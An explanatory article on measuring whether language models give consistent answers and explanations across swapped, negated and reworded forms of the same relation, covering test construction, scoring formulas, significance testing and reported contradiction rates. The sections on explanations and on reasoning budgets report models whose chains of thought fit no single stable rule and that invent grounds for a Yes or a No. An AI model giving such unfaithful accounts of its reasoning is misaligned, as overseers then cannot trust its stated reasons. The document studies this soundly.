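# Consistency of language models across equivalent forms of the same relation, in answers and in explanations

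## What does it mean for two questions to state the same relation?

A language model is consistent when its answers to related questions agree with one another, whether or not those answers are true. Relations are convenient for testing this. A relation is a link between two things in a fixed order, such as "X is larger than Y" or "X is a parent of Y". A speaker can change the form of a question about a relation by swapping the two things, using the opposite word, negating the sentence or just rewording it. Because these changes don't alter the facts about X and Y, the right answer to one form often determines the right answer to another. A tester who gives a model both forms can therefore detect a contradiction without knowing how big X or Y is.

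Suppose that X is in fact larger than Y. The right answers are then:

| Form | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Is X larger than Y? | Yes |
| Things swapped | Is Y larger than X? | No |
| Opposite word | Is X smaller than Y? | No |
| Things swapped and opposite word | Is Y smaller than X? | Yes |
| Negation | Is it false that X is larger than Y? | No |
| Paraphrase | Does X exceed Y in size? | Yes |

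The swap, the opposite word and the negation each turn the Yes into a No. Two such changes cancel out, which is why the fourth row goes back to Yes. Negations cancel each other in the same way. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, pile them up on purpose: if the question is whether it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals, the right answer is Yes, and a third "not" makes it No. (The wording of a negation needs some care. "Isn't X larger than Y?" contains a "not", but most English speakers hear it as a request for a Yes.)

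Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, built a test of 4,834 question pairs from the first four rows, using real places, people, books and films for X and Y. One example compares the areas of Buffalo, New York, and Lota, Chile. Buffalo is larger in their data, so a model should answer Yes when asked whether Buffalo is larger than Lota and when asked whether Lota is smaller than Buffalo. It should answer No to both questions when the names are swapped.

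### Converses and ties

The converse of a relation is the relation read from the other side. For example, "smaller than" is the converse of "larger than", and "child of" is the converse of "parent of". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relations* (2016) defines the converse of R as the relation that holds from x to y whenever R holds from y to x. The fourth row requires only this definition, which applies to any relation.

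Swapping the names alone preserves the right answer only for some relations. It does for "married to", which is symmetric: if X is married to Y, then Y is married to X. "Taller than" is asymmetric, because if X is taller than Y, then Y isn't taller than X. "Loves" is neither symmetric nor asymmetric. If X loves Y, then Y may or may not love X, so any combination of answers to the two questions is logically consistent.

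"Larger than" is asymmetric. It is also transitive, meaning that if X is larger than Y and Y is larger than Z, then X is larger than Z. A relation with both properties is a strict order. "Parent of" is asymmetric but not transitive, since the parent of a parent is a grandparent, so it isn't a strict order. Two questions are paired if their correct answers determine each other. The relation doesn't have to be transitive for this, but transitivity matters when a test links three or more things.

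"Larger than" is asymmetric, so answering Yes to both "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" is a contradiction for every X and Y. Both answers can be true only if "larger" changes meaning between the questions, say from area to population, and then the answers are about different relations.

If X and Y are the same size, No is the right answer to both "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" A double No is therefore a contradiction only if the tester has excluded ties, for instance by choosing things whose sizes clearly differ. Excluding ties doesn't help with "parent of", since most pairs of people are not parent and child in either direction. Arcuschin and colleagues removed pairs for which a double Yes or a double No might be defensible, so they can count either as a contradiction.

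Some pairs in the table don't have this problem. "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y smaller than X?" have the same correct answer even in a tie, when both answers are No. Exactly one of the statements "X is larger than Y" and "it is false that X is larger than Y" is true, whatever the sizes are.

Philosophers disagree about whether a relation and its converse are two relations. It seems obvious that Obama's being taller than Putin is the same state of affairs as Putin's being shorter than Obama. It is also plausible that "taller than" and "shorter than" are distinct relations, and that no single state of affairs arises from two distinct relations. These three claims can't all be true, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the consequences of rejecting one or another of them. Researchers can test a language model without settling this question, because the test requires only the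 weaker claim that neither sentence could be true without the other.

### Invariance and equivariance

Write f(x) for the model's answer to a question x, and g for some change to the form of the question. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, where "self-consistency" means agreement among a model's answers to related questions, distinguish two kinds of demand. Invariance is the demand that the answer stay put:

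f(g(x)) = f(x)

Equivariance is the demand that the answer change in a definite way, where g′ is the change that g ought to produce in the answer:

f(g(x)) = g′(f(x))

The paraphrase in the table calls for invariance. So does the fourth row, where the swap and the opposite word cancel. The plain swap, the plain opposite word and the negation call for equivariance, with g′ exchanging Yes and No: if f(x) is Yes for "Is X larger than Y?", then for the swapped question the model should give g′(Yes), which is No. (The original question is just the reference point. Invariance, for that matter, is the special case of equivariance in which g′ does nothing.)

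The correct g′ depends on the relation as well as the wording. Swapping the two items should reverse the answer for "larger than" (equivariance) and leave it unchanged for "married to" (invariance). For "loves" there is no g′, because the answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other. The swap rule for "larger than" also fails when the items are the same size, since No is then correct in both orders, but the negation rule still holds. If a test allows more than two answers, g′ has to cover those as well. Gu and Chen let models reply "Cannot be determined", and their g′ for negation leaves that reply unchanged, because someone who can't tell whether the ground is wet also can't tell whether it is not wet.

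Writing f as a function is an idealization. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get a Yes on one run and a No on the next. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore collected ten responses to each question and looked at the proportion of each answer.

### Consistent and wrong, inconsistent and half right

Neither equation depends on whether the answers are true. A model that has the sizes of X and Y backwards, but reasons correctly from there, would answer the six questions in the table No, Yes, Yes, No, Yes, No. These answers are consistent with each other even though all six are wrong.

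A model that answers Yes to everything would get three of the six questions right, an accuracy of 50%, as it would on any test where Yes is the right answer half the time. But it would contradict itself on every pair that calls for opposite answers. Accuracy alone would not distinguish it from a model that answers by coin toss, which also scores 50% on average but contradicts itself on only about half of those pairs. Nor would it distinguish either of them from a model that gets half the facts right and the other half backwards, and never contradicts itself.

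A model that always answers Yes would get full marks for consistency on a test made only of paraphrases, because both questions in each pair call for the same answer. To detect an answer bias (a tendency to say Yes, or No, regardless of the facts), a tester also needs some pairs whose two questions have different correct answers.

If a model says Yes to both halves of a swapped pair, one of the answers must be wrong, and the tester knows this without knowing which. Pres and colleagues emphasize the practical advantage that checking whether answers fit each other often requires no external source of truth. But two wrong answers that fit each other will pass the check.

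High accuracy on one form doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the others, even in fairly recent models. Gu and Chen wrote 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four reformulations, and ran several models on them in April 2026. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly with its optional reasoning mode off. It got all five questions right in only 60.3% of the families. Gu and Chen call the second figure "family consistency", but it is really a joint accuracy, the share of families in which every answer is correct, and the model with its facts backwards would score zero on it. Subtracting one figure from the other is more informative here. In 38.6% of the families the model got the base question right and then missed at least one question whose answer followed from it. (Some of those misses may be a "Cannot be determined" and not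 a flat contradiction.)

### Early tests

Researchers were running tests of this kind around 2020, on models that filled in missing words. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) asked such models to complete pairs like "Birds can ..." and "Birds cannot ...". The larger version of BERT, a widely used model of the time, ranked "fly" as the most likely ending for both. The models mostly seemed to rely on which words tend to occur together and ignore the "not". But after further training on labelled sentences from a small artificial corpus, BERT sorted unseen ones into true and false without a mistake.

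Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, did the same for paraphrase, and defined consistency as invariance under changes that preserve meaning. They collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. For example, "Homeland originally aired on ..." and "Homeland premiered on ..." should get the same television network. BERT-large gave matching answers for 61.1% of pattern pairs and the correct answer 48.1% of the time. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for the relation was 100% consistent but 23.1% accurate, the same problem as answering Yes to everything. As with ties, different answers don't always conflict, since Greece, for example, borders both Albania and Bulgaria. They therefore measured consistency only on relations that allow a single answer. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form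 on the Factual Consistency* (2023) revised their benchmark and kept that restriction. Elazar and colleagues cite earlier work by Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), who generated questions to check question-answering systems for consistency, and by Asai and Hajishirzi (2020), who used symmetry and transitivity to produce extra training questions.

### Explanations that follow the relation

A model that fills in a blank gives no reasons for its choice. Later models do, so their explanations can also be compared across forms. An explanation, broadly, is any account a model gives for its answer. A chain of thought is an explanation written step by step before the answer. Faithfulness is how far an explanation reports what produced the answer, which is separate from whether the explanation is true or convincing. For example, a model might answer No because it tends to answer No to questions of a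 certain kind, but give accurate geographical facts as its reasons.

Suppose a model answers Yes to "Is X larger than Y?" and explains that X covers 90 square kilometres, Y covers 40, and the thing with the greater area is larger. For the swapped question, "Is Y larger than X?", an explanation that follows the relation would use the same areas and rule to reach No. It can fail to do so by changing Y's area to 120, switching the rule from area to population, or keeping the areas and the rule but still answering Yes. The facts and rules in the two explanations should be ones that could all be accepted together, but they need not be identical, since two good explanations can rest on different evidence for the same conclusion.

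Arcuschin and colleagues give an example in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, applies different rules to two questions about the same relation. The Ajay River is in India, and the Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat, the model placed the river in the northern hemisphere and the salt flat in the southern, and correctly answered No. By that reasoning, the salt flat lies south of the river. But when asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, the model argued that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents, and answered No again. Over 200 runs of each question, it answered No 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. Each argument looks reasonable when read alone, but nobody could consistently accept both. Arcuschin and colleagues flag a pair of questions as unfaithful when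 the model's behaviour across the pair fits no "single, stable reasoning rule".

They describe agreement between forms as necessary for an explanation to be faithful to the model's internal computation, but not sufficient, because a model could give matching explanations for both questions and still have reached its answers in some other way.

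## How is a paired test built and scored?

A double Yes counts against a model only if both questions are clear and their right answers exclude each other. Most of the work in building a paired test goes into ensuring this. Arcuschin and colleagues documented each step of building their comparison test and measured how often their main safeguard failed, so theirs is a good example to follow.

### Choosing what to compare

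They started with 29 datasets from World Model, a collection of facts about places, people and works that Gurnee and Tegmark published in 2024. Each dataset covers one property of one kind of thing, such as the latitude of American cities, the running time of films or the birth dates of historical figures.

Comparisons between famous things are too easy to reveal much. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate every entry from 1 (obscure) to 10 (known to most people), and kept only those rated 5 or lower. Some of the remaining entries are still fairly well known. For example, one question asks whether J. M. Coetzee's *Summertime* has fewer pages than Neel Mukherjee's *The Lives of Others*. They also dropped ambiguous names, such as "Albert" on its own. They then looked up the true values with a web search tool and kept only entries with at least two sources.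 Harder questions presumably produce more contradictions, so the rates found this way may not apply to easier comparisons, such as France with Luxembourg.

The entries were then paired so that their two values differed by at least 5% of the property's full range, which excludes ties, and by at most 25%, which keeps the comparison from being obvious. Release dates also had to be at least two years apart, cities at least one degree apart, and large natural features at least ten degrees apart. Longitude comparisons excluded places near the 180-degree line, where east turns into west.

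Comparing two things, such as Buffalo and Lota, yields four questions, two with "larger" and two with "smaller". Arcuschin and colleagues score the two "larger" questions as one pair and the two "smaller" questions as another. The questions in a pair differ only in the order of the names, and the correct answer is Yes to one and No to the other. The test includes up to 100 pairs for each property and comparison word, for a total of 4,834 pairs and 9,668 questions.

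### Filtering out ambiguous questions

ChatGPT-4o also filtered the questions. It first checked each question alone, with the true values beside it, for more than one possible reading or a name that a reader might confuse with another. If the question passed, the model compared it with its swapped form and checked that answering Yes to both or No to both would be a contradiction. Three of the researchers read several dozen questions in every category, changed the filter's instructions and thresholds wherever they found a new kind of ambiguity, and generated the dataset again. They did this five times.

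As a result, the share of pairs that met the criteria for unfaithfulness fell from between 3.2% and 19.6%, depending on the model, in earlier versions of the test to between 0.04% and 13.5% in the final version. A good part of the apparent self-contradiction was probably models reading ambiguous questions in two defensible ways, so a contradiction rate from a test without such a filter is hard to interpret.

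To validate the filter, one researcher labelled 800 questions by hand without seeing its verdicts. Half of them came from the finished dataset and half from new pairs. The new pairs gave these counts:

| | Human: ambiguous | Human: clear |
|---|---|---|
| Filter: ambiguous | 45 | 73 |
| Filter: clear | 11 | 271 |

The filter marked 118 questions as ambiguous, and the human agreed on 45 of them, a precision of 0.381. The human found 56 ambiguous questions in all, so the filter's recall was 0.804. The low precision does little harm, since throwing out a clear question mostly makes the dataset smaller. A missed ambiguity is worse because it can be mistaken for a contradiction. The recall may be too high, because Arcuschin and colleagues chose the new pairs so that the filter had passed exactly half of them. If it passes more than half of an ordinary batch, it will miss a larger share of the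 ambiguous questions.

The share of pairs that remain ambiguous after filtering is more useful. The human found 2.0% of 300 kept pairs ambiguous, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 4.3%. At that rate, a dataset of 4,834 pairs would contain about 97 ambiguous ones. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 with the highest rate in the study, had about 650 flagged pairs, so ambiguity could account for only a small part of them. But the model with the lowest rate had only two flagged pairs. Both could be ambiguous, so someone would have to read them to know whether the model had contradicted itself.

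Some geography questions are probably still ambiguous, because a model might reasonably hesitate to say whether a river in India is "south of" a salt flat in Argentina. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore built another 2,650 pairs using places that differ in latitude but have nearly the same longitude, or the reverse, such as Maumee, Ohio, and Charlevoix, Michigan. Of the six models tested on these pairs, two had none flagged, while GPT-4o-mini had 9.06% flagged. All six rates were lower than on the main test, but clearer questions may not be the reason, because the main test also includes books, films and dates.

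Arcuschin and colleagues also let models decline to answer. The original prompt describes each question as having "a clear YES or NO answer", which pushes a model to choose even if it doesn't know. The revised prompt allowed "N/A" when neither answer was clearly right. They describe the effect as slight for most models, but it varied a great deal. The rate fell from 0.49% to 0.06% for ChatGPT-4o and from 2.17% to 1.03% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It barely moved for GPT-4o-mini (13.49% to 12.81%) and rose a little for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1.84% to 2.01%). Forced guessing seems to explain much of the problem for some models but very little for GPT-4o-mini.

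### The chance of a contradiction

Before scoring a pair, the tester has to classify each response as Yes, No or something else. Arcuschin and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for this, with instructions to label a reply like "No, I cannot verify" as unknown. Counting such replies as No would have inflated the number of pairs with two No answers.

Separating malformed answers from wrong ones can matter more than any statistical refinement. *Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (Andrieu and Sileo, 2026) tested models on pairs of problems in modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, and counted every malformed answer as wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 got both problems right in 65.0% of pairs. But both its answers were readable in only 72.5% of pairs, and it got both right in 89.7% of those.

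Now take a pair in which the right answers are Yes to one question and No to the other. Let p be the chance that the model says Yes where Yes is right, and p′ the chance that it says Yes where No is right. If the tester asks the questions in separate conversations, the answers are independent of each other and the chances multiply:

| Answer where Yes is right | Answer where No is right | Chance | Result |
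|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | pp′ | Contradiction |
| No | No | (1 − p)(1 − p′) | Contradiction |
| Yes | No | p(1 − p′) | Consistent and right |
| No | Yes | (1 − p)p′ | Consistent and wrong |

The chance of a contradiction is the sum of the first two rows:

C = pp′ + (1 − p)(1 − p′)

The third row is the joint accuracy. Ordinary accuracy is the average over the two questions, (p + 1 − p′)/2.

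Two invented cases show how these measures can differ. Suppose a model has p = 0.9 and p′ = 0.6. It contradicts itself with probability 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58. Its accuracy of 0.65 suggests modest knowledge of the subject, but its joint accuracy is only 0.36. A second model has p = p′ = 0.5, as if it tossed a coin for each answer. Its contradiction rate is 0.5, its accuracy is 0.5 and its joint accuracy is 0.25.

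The tester should apply the formula to each pair separately, then average the results. A model with half its facts right and half backwards never contradicts itself, but its average p and average p′ are both 0.5, so applying the formula to those averages would give a contradiction rate of 50%.

### Telling bias from uncertainty

Both invented models contradict themselves about half the time, but for different reasons. The coin-tosser is uncertain and gives a double Yes and a double No a quarter of the time each. The other model leans towards Yes, with a double Yes 54% of the time and a double No only 4% of the time.

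Exactly one of the two questions deserves a Yes. A model with no answer bias can be as unsure as it likes about which one, but its two chances of Yes should still add up to 1:

p + p′ = 1

The departure from this, b = p + p′ − 1, measures the bias. It is 0 for the coin-tosser and 0.5 for the other model, and it always equals the chance of a double Yes minus the chance of a double No. Write d = p − p′ for how far the model separates the two questions. Some algebra then turns the contradiction formula into

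C = (1 + b² − d²)/2

Bias raises the contradiction rate, and telling the questions apart lowers it. If b is 0, C can't exceed one half, so a higher rate on a pair is a sign of bias. A biased model can also have a lower rate. For example, a model with p = 1 and p′ = 0.4 contradicts itself only 40% of the time, and every contradiction is a Yes to both questions.

Arcuschin and colleagues flag pairs by bias, although they describe their criterion in terms of accuracy. They require the model's accuracy on the two questions to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Accuracy is p on one question and 1 − p′ on the other, so the difference is the size of b. The invented model with p = 0.9 and p′ = 0.6 exactly meets this threshold, while the coin-tosser has a difference of zero, despite contradicting itself half the time. They also require the model's answers across all questions with the same property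 and comparison word to lean towards Yes or No by at least 5%, and the model to do worse on the question whose right answer goes against that lean. These two conditions help to exclude pairs where the model happened to recall a wrong fact for one of the questions. A rate of 1% on this test therefore means that 1% of pairs show a strong lean that fits a wider pattern. The share of answers that contradict each other could be much higher.

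### Baselines

A joint accuracy of 30% is hard to interpret without knowing what a strategy that ignores the questions would score. The table below compares two such strategies, tossing a coin and always answering Yes. In opposite-answer pairs, one correct answer is Yes and the other is No. In same-answer pairs, both are Yes or both are No, and the table assumes these two cases are equally common.

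| Strategy | Opposite-answer pairs: contradictions | Opposite-answer pairs: joint accuracy | Same-answer pairs: contradictions | Same-answer pairs: joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Always say Yes | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Opposite-answer pairs expose a model that always says Yes, but they miss one that says Yes to any question with "larger" in it and No to any question with "smaller", whatever the names are. Asked whether X is larger than Y and whether X is smaller than Y, this model answers Yes and No, which looks consistent. A same-answer pair, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y smaller than X?", exposes it because the model still answers Yes and No when the two answers should match.

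*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tests each conclusion with two questions that have opposite right answers: whether it holds and whether it fails to hold. A question that opens "Is it not correct that ..." can bias a model toward agreeing with the questioner, so the test also uses the more neutral "Is it true that ..." and "Is it false that ...".

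Andrieu and Sileo guarded against a subtler shortcut, in which a model ignores the logic and answers from the stated rule alone. The two problems in each of their pairs have the same premises and conclusion but differ in one stated rule, which reverses the right answer. The shortcut would work if one rule usually went with Yes, so they built a core set of 160 pairs in which each rule goes with Yes exactly as often as with No. A model that answers from the rule alone gets both problems right in half of these pairs and both wrong in the other half, so the baseline for getting both right is 50%, not the 25% expected from random guessing.

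Without reasoning mode, four of the five models Andrieu and Sileo tested scored between 2.5% and 25.0%. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 4.4%, far below the 25% expected from coin flips. A score that low usually means the model gave the same answer to both problems in a pair. Andrieu and Sileo measure this directly with an answer-change rate, the share of pairs in which the two answers differ. With reasoning on and the same prompts, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 88.1%.

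Joint accuracy also depends on how many questions have to be right at once. Random guessing gets five Yes-or-No questions all right about 3% of the time. A model that gets 95% of questions right, with its errors scattered at random, would get all five right in only 77% of families. Gu and Chen's family scores are based on five questions at a time, so they aren't comparable with scores on pairs.

### Ruling out luck

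Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model answers 200 opposite-answer pairs once each and contradicts itself on 40 of them, with 30 double Yeses and 10 double Nos. McNemar's test (1947) can be used to assess whether the 30 to 10 split suggests a bias towards Yes or could be luck. It compares two measurements on the same cases and uses only the discordant ones, where one measurement is right and the other wrong.

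Here the two measurements are the answer where Yes is right and the answer where No is right. A double Yes gets only the Yes question right, and a double No gets only the No question right. The discordant pairs are therefore exactly the contradictions. If the model has no overall bias, they should split like tosses of a fair coin. With m double Yeses and n double Nos, the test statistic, in the version that *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses, is

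χ² = (|m − n| − 1)² / (m + n)

For 30 and 10, this gives 9.0. If contradictions were equally likely to go either way, the value would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so the lean towards Yes is probably real. If the 40 contradictions had split 20 and 20, the contradiction rate would still have been 20%, but the value would have been 0.025 and the test would have given no evidence of bias.

The formula is an approximation that needs a fair number of discordant cases. When there are fewer than 25, *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact version, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a small example with 20 problems. A new method solves eight that the old one failed, and fails one that the old one solved. If each of these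 nine were a fair coin toss, the probability of a split at least as uneven as eight to one would be 20/512, or about 0.04. The calculation leaves out the other 11 problems, which either both methods solved or both failed.

The same test can compare two models, with "both answers right" as the measurement. It can detect much smaller differences than checking whether the two models' error bars overlap. In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which tests ways of turning written instructions into automated workflows, each method's success rate was uncertain by 15 to 25 percentage points in either direction. The paired test still found a clear gain of 24.3 points for one method with GPT-5.3-chat, an OpenAI model. However, detecting a very small difference still takes a very large number of questions. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*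 (2026), two models' results differed on 241 questions, 121 in favour of one and 120 in favour of the other. Telling those two models apart would take around 2.4 million questions.

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. In a comparison test they often aren't, because the "larger" pair and the "smaller" pair about Buffalo and Lota depend on the same two facts. The usual remedy is resampling. The tester draws pairs at random from the test, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are as many as in the original, and then recomputes the score. After repeating this a few thousand times, the tester uses the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores as the error bar. Related questions have to be drawn together, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) draws whole questions with all their paraphrases. Arcuschin and colleagues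 resampled question pairs 2,000 times. Drawing each pair of things with all four of its questions would have been stricter, so their error bars may be slightly too narrow.

Treating related questions as independent can make a result look either more or less certain than it is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error that accounts for this grouping was about three times the naive one, which ignores it. With opposite-answer pairs, the naive standard error can instead be too large. A model that always says Yes gets exactly one question right in every pair, so its accuracy is always 50% and the correct standard error is zero, but the naive formula gives a positive one.

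### Asking more than once

One answer to each question can show that a model leans one way overall, but not whether a particular contradiction came from bias or uncertainty. To estimate p and p′ for a single pair, the tester has to ask each question several times. Repetition also makes the average score more precise. Miller splits the variance of the score into one part from the choice of questions and another from randomness in the answers. Asking each question K times divides only the second part by K. In his example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, asking twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third, and asking four times halves it. Repetition can never reduce it by more than two thirds, so any further reduction requires more questions.

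Arcuschin and colleagues collected ten answers to each question, few enough for luck to affect the results. Their 50-point threshold is met when at least 15 of the 20 answers in a pair are the same. Random Yes/No answers would include at least 15 Yeses about 2% of the time. If the answers to a group of questions lean towards Yes, about 2% of the pairs on which the model is guessing would therefore be flagged by accident. That matters because the rates under study are around 1%. To check for such accidents, they collected 100 answers to each question in the flagged pairs for the eight models with the lowest rates. On average, 76% of the pairs still met the criteria, so roughly a quarter of the flagged pairs for those models may have been flukes or borderline cases.

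A tester can instead remove the randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks its most likely next word. Miller advises against this unless the tester wants to study the model at that setting. The objection is strong for paired tests. Suppose a model answers in one word, with p = 0.55 and p′ = 0.51. When its answers are sampled, it is close to tossing a coin and contradicts itself half the time. At temperature zero it would say Yes to both questions every time, and a slight preference for Yes would look like a firm bias. If p′ were 0.49 instead, the model would never contradict itself at temperature zero. Gu and Chen used temperature zero for every model that allowed it, and Andrieu and Sileo used it for their main runs, so their scores can't distinguish a near-tie from a settled answer.

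### Scoring probabilities directly

If the answer is a single token (a word or piece of a word), the tester can skip sampling and read p directly, because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Miller recommends using these probabilities when they are available and the model doesn't write out its reasoning first.

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, base a scoring system on this idea. Their benchmark, PROBCT (Probabilistic Consistency Tests), turns each prediction into a statement that is true or false, for example that "dog" is a valid way to finish "A golden retriever is a ...". A logical formula specifies which combinations of true and false are consistent across several such statements. For negation, "dog" should be valid after exactly one of "is a" and "is not a". The score is the total probability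 of the combinations that satisfy the formula, a calculation known as weighted model counting.

For two statements with probabilities p and p′, exactly one of which should hold, the score is

p(1 − p′) + (1 − p)p′

This is 1 − C from the earlier formula, the chance that the model does *not* contradict itself. The invented model with p = 0.9 and p′ = 0.6 scores 0.42. Other formulas are scored in the same way. "If a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal" is false only when the first part is true and the second false, so it scores 1 − p(1 − p′).

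Some formulas are easier to satisfy than others. With every probability set to one half, "exactly one of two" scores 0.5, an if-then statement scores 0.75, and the transitivity formula, in which two premises lead to a conclusion, scores 0.875. Richardson and colleagues therefore rescale:

ρ = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A ρ of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative value is worse than the baseline. The invented model scores (0.42 − 0.5)/0.5 = −0.16. For a pair of this kind, ρ equals d² − b², so a model beats the baseline only if it separates the two statements by more than its bias. Richardson and colleagues also report the share of examples in which the model beats the baseline.

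Scoring is difficult because a true completion can have a low next-token probability. "Airplane" truthfully completes "A computer is not an ...", but so do thousands of other words, and the probability is spread among them. Richardson and colleagues correct for this by raising each token's odds according to how many plausible alternatives it has. Before the correction, SmolLM2-135M, a very small open model, gives "airplane" a probability of at most a few per cent after both "is an" and "is not an". The correction changes the probability to 0.58 after "is not an" and 0.001 after "is an".

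PROBCT was run on 12 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with up to 14 billion parameters and no training as assistants. On negation, the models beat the baseline in only 15.9% to 23.1% of examples. However, the formula also counts it as a failure when a model gives "dog" a low probability after both "is a" and "is not a", which isn't a contradiction. The scores can also depend on the choice of correction. On examples like "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the largest Gemma model beat the baseline less than a quarter of the time with the standard correction, and 44.4% and 59.4% of the time with two alternatives. The negation scores stayed low with all three corrections, so they are the more robust finding.

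The larger models did worse on transitivity. Gemma 3 fell from 81.0% with 270 million parameters to 40.4% with 12 billion. Richardson and colleagues attribute this to larger models giving more probability to the specific premise ("dog") and less to the broader conclusion ("mammal"), and they warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. People probably write "A golden retriever is a dog" more often than "A golden retriever is a mammal". A model that learns this pattern can violate the formula without being wrong about biology.

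PROBCT needs access to token probabilities and works only where the critical word is a single token. It also can't score a model that reasons before it answers, because the probability of Yes then depends on the chain of thought the model writes. The tester still has to sample responses from such models.

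## How often do models contradict themselves when they compare things?

The rate varies widely between models. Arcuschin and colleagues flagged about one pair of questions in seven for the worst model they tested, and two pairs out of 4,834 for the best. They tested 15 frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Qwen (Alibaba's model family), all dating from 2024 or the first half of 2025. That total counts Claude 3.7 Sonnet three times, with different settings. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B as a baseline because it had been trained only to continue text, not to act as an assistant. The study leaves out OpenAI's reasoning models because OpenAI doesn't publish their chains of thought.

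### Which pairs count

A pair of questions is flagged only if it meets three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions has to differ by at least 50 points, the model has to lean towards Yes or No by at least 5 points across all questions of that kind, and its errors on the pair have to lean the same way.

For example, on questions about the Ajay River and the Salar de Arizaro, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 99% of the time when the correct answer was No but only 37% of the time when it was Yes, a gap of 62 points in favor of No.

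Requiring the model to lean toward one answer across similar questions ties each flagged pair to a general tendency, but it also excludes some real contradictions. For example, a model might say Yes every time to both questions about two particular books, but the pair wouldn't count if the model had no general lean on questions about book lengths.

### The rates

| Model | Flagged pairs | 95% interval | Approximate number |
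|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 12.57–14.47% | 652 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 6.68–8.16% | 359 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 5.85–7.24% | 316 |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | 3.92–5.09% | 218 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (baseline) | 3.25% | 2.76–3.74% | 157 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 1.76–2.60% | 105 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% | 1.70–2.49% | 101 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 1.84% | 1.47–2.23% | 89 |
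| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% | 0.92–1.55% | 59 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% | 0.31–0.70% | 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% | 0.29–0.65% | 22 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% | 0.22–0.55% | 18 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% | 0.22–0.55% | 18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64,000-token budget | 0.25% | 0.12–0.39% | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% | 0.06–0.27% | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1,024-token budget | 0.04% | 0.00–0.10% | 2 |

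Models that reason at length before answering are mostly near the bottom of the table, but more reasoning didn't always help. The budget in the Claude rows is the maximum number of tokens the model can use for thinking. Raising it from 1,024 to 64,000 increased the number of flagged pairs from 2 to about 12.

Arcuschin and colleagues read some of the responses to find out why. With the small budget, the model often declined to answer for lack of information, whereas with the large one it reasoned for longer and invented grounds for a Yes or a No. The small-budget version gave at least one undecided response to 27.1% of the questions, against 6.5% for the large-budget version. The small-budget version was also undecided at least once on about 80% of the pairs flagged at the large budget. Its 0.04% rate therefore partly reflects how often it declined to answer. Consistent with this, Claude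 3.5 Haiku's rate fell from 7.42% to 4.76% when the prompt allowed "N/A".

A newer model isn't necessarily more consistent either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking has four times the rate of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, although the two are about equally accurate on the test. Nor does the problem begin with assistant training, since the Llama baseline has a higher rate than Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. (This isn't a perfect comparison. The two come from different releases, and the baseline needed five worked examples in its prompt, all written by the Instruct model.)

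### How sturdy the rates are

Temperature made little difference to GPT-4o-mini's rate, which was 13.1% at 0.3, 13.7% at the default of 0.7 and 12.7% at 1.0. The flagged pairs came from much the same groups of questions each time. This check covers only the model with the highest rate, so it is weak evidence about whether a model with 20 flagged pairs would have the same 20 at another temperature.

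The choice of judge mattered even less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sorted responses into Yes, No and undecided, and a human reader agreed with it almost perfectly on a sample of 300. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same label to 99.3% of responses from three models, and the share of flagged pairs changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. Oddly, the rates in this comparison are far above the main ones (32.3% against 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini). So the two judges agree, but their agreement doesn't independently confirm the main figures.

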